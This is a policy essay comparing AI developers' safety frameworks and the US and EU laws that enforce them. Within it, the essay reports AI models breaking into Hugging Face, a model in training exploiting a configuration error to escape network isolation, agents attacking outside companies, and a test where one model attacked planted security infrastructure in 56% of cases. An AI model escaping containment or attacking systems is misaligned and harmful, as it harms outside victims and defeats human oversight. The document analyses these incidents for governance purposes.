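The evidence was substantial. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file, and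 another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted it cautiously.

At this point, the framework instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only part of its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run and many other workloads were still on hold, but some training and evaluation of Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September,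 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

Whether OpenAI kept this promise depends on two ambiguous points in the framework. The duty to halt begins when a model "reaches" the threshold, which could mean 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached it, or the later date when OpenAI decided that it had. The duty ends once OpenAI has specified the necessary standards, which the 2025 framework left for OpenAI to write. If the security requirements described on 18 August were those standards, OpenAI probably complied. If they were only a partial substitute, the continued work on Astra after 7 August is hard to reconcile with the framework's text. Outsiders can't settle the question from the framework, because OpenAI wrote the standard while it was already developing the model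 that had to meet it.

OpenAI did make expensive changes. After 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only during training and evaluation. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. It also withheld Astra's advanced hacking abilities from ordinary users and gave them first to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI admitted that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses.

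OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards is encouraging but incomplete. In its tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an attacker tries 20 different requests, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including abuse classifiers and closer scrutiny of risky accounts. But the refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. OpenAI also planted opportunities for models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure when they could not solve their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, unless Astra was better at recognising the traps.

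Accidents prompted much of OpenAI's restraint that year. The company attributed the August slowdown to both Astra's results and the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, but in its September post it linked the two-week pause to the incident. After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them in its own research environment, where the danger arose.

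In a second accident, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get past its network isolation and reach part of the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. By then OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

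Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2026 without a framework. Its models had just broken into another firm, so it had strong reasons to slow down anyway, including its reputation, its customers and the prospect of regulation. The monitoring rule for Astra is the best evidence that the framework mattered, because OpenAI introduced it when it decided the model might be Critical and tied it to that finding. The 11-day halt is much weaker evidence, because almost any responsible company would have stopped after such an escape.

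On 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, even though the model had reached "Critical". It specialises in finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers in its programme for authorised security work. There is a good case for this, because defenders can repair flaws they know about. But the protection then depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets its customers, which a test of the model cannot measure.

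### When the promise changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this meant in practice that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

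Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, which depend on its competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
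| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections match theirs |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research. The policy contains no promise to delay a model merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The promises to delay also exclude what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one of them is careless. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is true of any company even without a policy.

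Anthropic openly describes protections that it believes safety would require but has not promised to provide. Its policy recommends that developers apply roughly SL4 security, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, to a model that could replace the experts needed to create novel biological weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses.

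Anthropic's justification is that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is possible, but only if the pause speeds rivals up, or deprives them of Anthropic's safety research, enough to add more risk than it removes. Suppose Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the annual chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add three. If Anthropic's pause removes its own point, the total rises only if the rivals' contribution grows from three points to more than four. Anthropic does not estimate that effect, and it states that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

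OpenAI paused important work twice over one summer and autumn and was still releasing leading models in November, which is some evidence against the bleakest version of the argument. But the pauses were short. Rivals have little time to get ahead during an 11-day pause, whereas a company that paused for a year could lose its position.

Anthropic has also revised what its thresholds mean. In February 2026 it reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automated research, and that this took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. The new policy replaced that threshold, and Anthropic amended the replacement in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools have made research dramatically faster but overall progress is steady because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic reasons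 that such a trend might continue. The argument is coherent, but the company is narrowing the definition as its own models get closer to meeting it.

OpenAI has also changed its promises. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Its earlier framework had reserved the "Critical" level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief, so OpenAI had once thought the danger serious enough to measure. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society has to provide part of the answer to persuasive AI but denied that this excused the developer. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to respond if a rival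 releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its promises, like Anthropic's, depend partly on what competitors do.

In August 2026, OpenAI began to change its framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite followed the break-in and the results for Astra. This time the company wanted to add safeguards throughout training, because it had discovered that its models could be dangerous during research. A company that revises its own framework can therefore make it stricter, but OpenAI was rewriting the rules in the same weeks in which they applied to its most important model.

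None of this shows that Anthropic's or OpenAI's models became less safe when either company dropped a promise. Showing that would require comparing the protections in use before and after each revision with those the company would have adopted under the old text.

### Speed, expertise and competition

The best argument for voluntary frameworks is that they came before the laws. Anthropic published its policy two years before California's SB 53 became law, and GovAI credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document on how its practices align with legal requirements, and uses its Preparedness Framework for work that also goes beyond those requirements. Governments would probably have had less to write into the statutes if they had waited until they could define a dangerous capability themselves.

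Companies can also change a framework quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, including four in the last four months, a pace few legislatures could match. A regulator might well have spent years enforcing the original three-month testing interval after the people running the tests had concluded that it made the tests worse. But the nine versions are also the main evidence against relying on voluntary frameworks, because a company that can correct a bad rule in a month can remove an inconvenient one just as fast. Anthropic publishes a log of the changes and requires its board to approve them, which makes it visible when the company weakens a commitment but does not prevent it from doing so.

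OpenAI's expertise does not by itself justify letting the company decide how much risk the public bears. Its staff understood Astra's abilities better than any outsider could, and they needed that knowledge to design the tests and safeguards. Banks likewise know more about their loans than their supervisors do, but the supervisors still set capital requirements.

The claim that voluntary arrangements encourage openness has more merit. Anthropic disclosed evaluations that were three days late, and OpenAI described an escape from its own network controls. A company facing a penalty for each lapse might have been less forthcoming. But OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about the Hugging Face break-in, which had an outside victim, and public disclosures can't show how many lapses went undisclosed.

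Competition is the most serious difficulty, as the companies themselves accept. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. OpenAI has since proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies do not suffer commercially. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна) adds that the first test would be whether developers can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough.

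Such proposals may also suit companies that can already afford the safeguards, which is a reason to examine the details, though Anthropic does ask regulators in its policy to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Still, a promise binds only the company that makes it, and developers that promise nothing can raise costs for the rest. Under Anthropic's recommendations, the security that a dangerous model needs depends on the strongest likely attackers outside any credible safety regime, so each capable developer that stays outside may force those inside to spend more. OpenAI also reports attempts to distil its models, which means training new models to imitate their answers. A developer that copied Astra this way could acquire some of its abilities without making any of OpenAI's promises.

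## How do current laws turn an evaluation result into a duty?

Some of these promises now have legal force. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. New York will be able to do so from 1 January 2027 and Illinois from 1 January 2028. None of the three states specifies a level of hacking or biological ability at which a company must act. They use computing power and revenue to determine which companies to cover, and let each company decide which test results call for which protections. The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power over what happens next, but companies that follow its code of practice still set their own thresholds.

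### Computing power and revenue set the scope

The three state laws share most of their definitions, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other material changes after the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

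Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must write a safety framework, comply with it and publish summaries of their risk assessments.

Neither limit measures how dangerous a model is. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little does not have to write a framework, however good its model is at hacking. A company that achieves the same ability with less computation may be outside the laws altogether. In the findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

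The 10²⁶ figure is older than any of the three laws. It mirrors the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. New York's original bill also required computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the state later adopted California's definition.

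From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify this. Both considerations favour definitions based on computing power over those based on capability, because a developer can plan its computation in advance but learns what a model can do only by testing it.

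### The company's own thresholds decide which protections are due

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, three of which connect measurement to action. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

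Each developer must comply with its own written framework, so the same test result can create a legal duty for one company and none for another. Suppose Company A promises in its framework to restrict access to any model that completes a simulated network attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts, while Company B sets the threshold at 9. If a model succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, Company A would have to restrict access to it. Company B could legally release the same model to everyone, provided it published a summary of its assessment and the results.

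The statutes limit what a framework has to address. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

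The definition covers hacking more narrowly than weapons. Helping a person make a biological weapon can count, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that made criminals far more effective while they supervised each step would seem to fall outside the definition, even if it led to billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking is broader in this respect, since a model can reach it by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. If OpenAI broke a promise about supervised hacking, it could argue that the promise did not concern catastrophic risk and so was never part of its legal framework. The statutes do not settle whether that argument is valid. The question matters more because OpenAI has a separate document on legal requirements, and a promise might bind the company only if it appears in the right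 document.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53 would not have prevented this even if the commitment had been part of Anthropic's legal framework, and Anthropic would only have had to explain the change. The 30-day allowance appears to let a company release a model under a revised standard before the public has seen the revision.

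The laws require less disclosure for a model used only inside the company. They define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not require a public report. Instead, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the regulator to agree to one. The lighter disclosure rules for internal use could matter, given that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside the company's testing environment.

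New York's framework requirement is somewhat stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write rules to implement it, including additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could therefore require better evidence without new legislation, though the act does not expressly authorize it to set capability thresholds.

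The bill the legislature originally passed in June 2025, S. 6953-B, went further and would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law contains no such ban. It is clearer about whom it covers and what they must publish, but no more specific about how safe a model has to be. On 15 May 2026, Senator Gounardes introduced a bill that would require minimum standards for frameworks (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). At that point it was still a proposal on its way to committee.

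There are good reasons to leave the thresholds to companies at first. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and then checks their claims.

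SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. California's Office of Emergency Services receives risk summaries and reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but the act gives neither the power to test a model. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Until it has one, the state will depend heavily on evidence from the companies whose claims it is supposed to check.

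### When the duties start

Published summaries disagree about some of the dates. The table below uses the dates in the New York and Illinois statutes. For California, it uses DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), because SB 53 does not state a start date.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
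| Publish a transparency report with each new model | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement with the state | No such duty | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Hire an independent compliance auditor | No such duty | No such duty | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer if that is later |

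California's law is the only one of the three already in force. Hochul signed New York's original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027 as the act's effective date, but the amended text sets it at 1 January.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027 but postpones the framework and the audit until 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes many substantive duties as beginning in 2028, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "certain obligations" and names only the audit. The two firms also give different signing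 dates, 6 and 7 July 2026.

The Illinois act sets no later start date for transparency reports, so the duty to publish them should begin in 2027. But a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. The most likely reading is that a company with no Illinois framework in 2027 would publish the basic facts and have little to report about its assessments. Large developers will already need frameworks in California and New York, so the gap should make little difference to them.

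### The EU: a lower limit and a stronger regulator

The EU's AI Act also uses computing power, but only to create a presumption. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Evidence about capability can therefore bring a model within the European rules, whereas the American states would have to change their definitions to cover such a model.

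Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

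Unlike the American laws, Article 55 makes mitigation a duty in its own right, so a company cannot avoid it by writing a lax framework. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain, so someone still has to decide whether a given safeguard is enough.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the developer decide first whether a model's risk is acceptable. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based mainly on capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so that the company has planned for the next step. The company allows a margin for error when it judges the risk. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk enough.

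A signatory's evaluation can thus lead to a binding stop, but only if the signatory reaches that conclusion itself. It must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Company B could still set its hacking tier at 9 successes out of 10, but unlike in California, it would have to justify that choice to a regulator that can dispute whether the resulting protections satisfy the law.

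The Code also requires signatories to consider four risks, whatever their own frameworks cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Its description of hacking includes making attacks easier for malicious people, so it covers attacks supervised by a criminal, which the American definition seems to omit. A signatory that removes manipulation from its own framework, as OpenAI did in 2025, must still consider it under the Code.

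Signing the Code is voluntary and has a modest legal effect. Under Article 55, developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts a harmonised technical standard. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which only the standard would provide. A developer that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission can take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

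The Commission can evaluate a model itself and, under Article 93, request that the developer mitigate a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. None of the three American laws gives a state regulator this power. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

### The American order on testing before release

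The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement for testing developers' models before release. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the order also aims to strengthen the defences of federal systems and critical infrastructure, and directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions for crimes such as using AI agents to gain unlawful access to data.

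Under President Trump's AI order, developers that volunteer give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order also set a 60-day deadline for work by several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the NSA will administer classified benchmarks, and calls the arrangement the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, although the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements to test companies' models for risks in hacking, biology and chemistry. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces that earlier work to the Biden administration and suggests that the new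 arrangement may build on it.

A bad result does not oblige a participating company to delay its release or add a safeguard. Officials could still use the 30 days to warn agencies and infrastructure operators, or press the company to wait, which a company that hopes to sell to the government might find hard to refuse. These effects depend on the company's goodwill and on how officials use what they learn. The criminal provisions apply to people who commit crimes with a model, not to a developer whose model performs alarmingly in a test.

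The public may not learn the result either. The benchmarks are classified, and all three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect national security. A developer that redacts something must describe and justify the omission as far as security permits.

### One hacking result under five regimes

| Regime | Who falls within it | Who sets the capability threshold | What a dangerous result triggers | Who can stop a release |
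|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for those above $500 million in revenue | The developer | The protections in the developer's framework, and a published summary | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed, from 1 January 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The developer | The same as in California | The developer, though it may not deploy without filing a disclosure statement |
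| Illinois's SB 315 (signed, phased in over 2027 and 2028) | The same as in California | The developer | The same from 2028, with a yearly compliance audit | The same as in New York |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | The developer, if it follows the Code, subject to challenge by the Commission | Mitigation, and no release if a Code signatory judges the risk unacceptable | The developer, while the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
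| US executive order of June 2026 (in force) | Developers that volunteer | Federal agencies choose the tests, but no threshold binds the developer | No binding protection | The developer |

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it worldwide on 1 February 2027. The company's tests show that the model can take over a poorly defended corporate network without human help. In its framework, the company rates this ability "high" and promises restricted access and close monitoring for any model that has it.

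In California, SB 53 requires the company to keep that promise and to publish a summary of the assessment and its results no later than the release. If the company gives everyone unrestricted access, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, but SB 53 doesn't let the Attorney General block the release.

New York's act will impose the same duties, and will also forbid the company from developing, deploying or operating the model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but filing does not depend on a safety test. A company with an alarming test result could therefore lawfully release its model with the safeguards it had chosen, as long as its statement was complete and current.

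Illinois will also require a disclosure statement by then, but not compliance with the framework. If the company still offered the model without the promised restrictions in January 2028, Illinois could also seek a penalty, and an outside auditor would have to check whether the company had substantially complied.

In the EU, the company has to mitigate the risk even if its own framework doesn't commit it to doing so. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it compares the evaluation result with its risk tiers and decides whether to proceed. The Commission could disagree, test the model itself and request restrictions.

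The company could also submit the model for federal testing in January. If the government's testers used a larger token budget and found that the model can break into well-defended networks too, the order would not require the company to act on the finding, but the company's position under state law would change. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that published its own milder result, knowing that a government test contradicted it, would have trouble relying on that exception. A voluntary test can therefore affect a company's mandatory duty under state law, even though that duty does not mention the test.

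Small changes to the facts would considerably change the company's duties, even if the model were just as good at hacking. If the company had trained the model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, none of the state laws would apply, but the European rules still would. If its revenue had been $400 million, the three states would require only incident reports and basic facts about the model.

### Did OpenAI break California's law?

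California's law faced a public test about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the first model to reach "high" for hacking under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote more cautiously in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was treating the model as High but did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

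The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without all the protections its framework required. The group argued that this broke the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

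The complaint concerned safeguards against the model itself, which are supposed to prevent it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had added some safeguards against people who misuse the model. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help with stealing credentials. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also describes automated monitors that send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with less hacking ability.

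OpenAI replied that its framework requires those additional protections only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify its meaning.

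The critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

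OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. It treated the model as having reached the hacking threshold, although it lacked definitive evidence of this. It had no definitive test for autonomy, but took the absence of a demonstration as a reason not to apply the protections. The absence of a demonstration is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and Nolan reports that OpenAI was still working on better ways to measure autonomy. If OpenAI had used the more cautious standard for both abilities, the protections would probably have been required even under its own reading of the framework.

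That does not prove OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it assesses its thresholds, but sets no standard of proof and no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Its good-faith exception covers statements about risk and compliance, not a failure to comply with the framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its interpretation might therefore protect its public claim that it had complied, but a court could still find that the framework required more.

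The Midas Project's point about timing is persuasive. A company that finds its framework ambiguous can amend it, and SB 53 sets out how to publish and justify a material change. A clarification in a system card is harder to assess. If the clarification changed what the framework required, OpenAI should have published a modified framework. Otherwise, OpenAI's case depends on what the original words meant.

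OpenAI attracted the complaint partly because it rated the model High as a precaution. A developer that waited for definitive proof could have released the same model with fewer legal duties, because its framework would not yet have required anything. A law that enforces companies' own ratings may therefore penalise caution unless it also sets a minimum standard of evidence for reaching or ruling out a threshold.

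No authority had made an official finding when Nolan reported the dispute on 10 February. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not bring such a case itself. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which need only adopt a plan of their choice, follow it and be honest about it.

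When OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra in August 2026, SB 53 had been in force for seven months. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework for the purposes of that law, OpenAI's promise in it to "halt further development" was no longer purely voluntary. Whether a partial pause was enough would then be a question for the Attorney General and the courts, as well as for OpenAI.

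## Should governments or companies write the safety baseline?

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, the dispute was over what OpenAI had meant by its own words, because the law contains no state standard to compare them with. California may soon write one. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which a state agency published on 16 November 2026, recommends baseline safety, security and transparency standards that would bind the major developers of advanced AI. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature approves them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

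In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits, an emergency shutdown mechanism and clearer liability for harm. SB 53 followed as a compromise. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked for the new recommendations in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked outside companies. The accidents made regulation more popular, but they do not show whether a state can write a better standard than a developer can.

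### Four premises for a mandated baseline

A mandated baseline is a minimum standard that the state writes and every company covered by the law must meet. The case for one has four premises: competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, some of the harm companies cause falls on others, outsiders cannot verify companies' promises, and a common minimum removes the cautious companies' disadvantage.

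A simplified example shows how competition interacts with harm that developers don't pay for. Two rival developers each decide whether to apply a safeguard that costs $200 million. A developer that skips it can release its model sooner and take $500 million of business from a rival that applies it. Skipping it also creates $1 billion of expected harm, and the developer bears a tenth of that. The table shows the result for one developer.

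| | Rival applies the safeguard | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer applies the safeguard | −$200 million | −$700 million |
| Developer skips it | +$400 million | −$100 million |

The developer is $600 million better off skipping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. If both skip it, the public bears $1.8 billion of expected harm that the companies could have prevented by spending $400 million. With these figures, neither company would want a common rule, since each loses less when both skip than when both comply. If each bore 30% of the harm, each would still gain by skipping, but both would prefer a rule binding both. A company in that position can sincerely ask for regulation while declining to adopt the safeguard alone.

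There is good evidence that companies lose ground to competitors when they adopt slow or expensive protections. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it feared that less careful rivals would set the pace. OpenAI did not visibly lose its position after its short pauses in 2026, so the evidence is weaker for protections that delay a release by only a few weeks.

Apart from a baseline, the main way to make companies bear the cost of harm is to hold them liable for it. In the example, a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would apply the safeguard without a rule requiring it. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and after an AI-assisted attack, a court may struggle to establish which model the attacker used. Liability therefore works best for moderate harms with a traceable cause, and the case for a baseline is strongest for catastrophes.

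The premise about verification is largely true. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote after Newsom's veto, found that developers do not always volunteer information about their safety practices, their tests before release or their models' later effects, according to Jackson's (2025) summary in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. But this finding supports disclosure and audits, which a law can require without setting a safety standard. If a developer promises to restrict only models that succeed in 9 of 10 simulated attacks, an auditor can confirm that it kept this weak promise, but the developer could still leave a model that succeeds in 8 of 10 unrestricted.

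A common minimum removes the cautious company's disadvantage only if breaking the rule costs a developer more, on average, than the $600 million it gains. The rule must also reach the relevant competitors, and a developer abroad that lets people download its model may be hard to reach. The minimum has to reduce risk as well, because requiring every developer to run the same useless test would treat them equally without protecting anyone. Much therefore depends on whether the state knows enough to write a good minimum.

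### What companies know, and how fast they can act

Supporters of company-written frameworks argue that developers have better information, that the technology changes too fast for regulators, that governments lack expertise, and that uniform rules would burden small firms.

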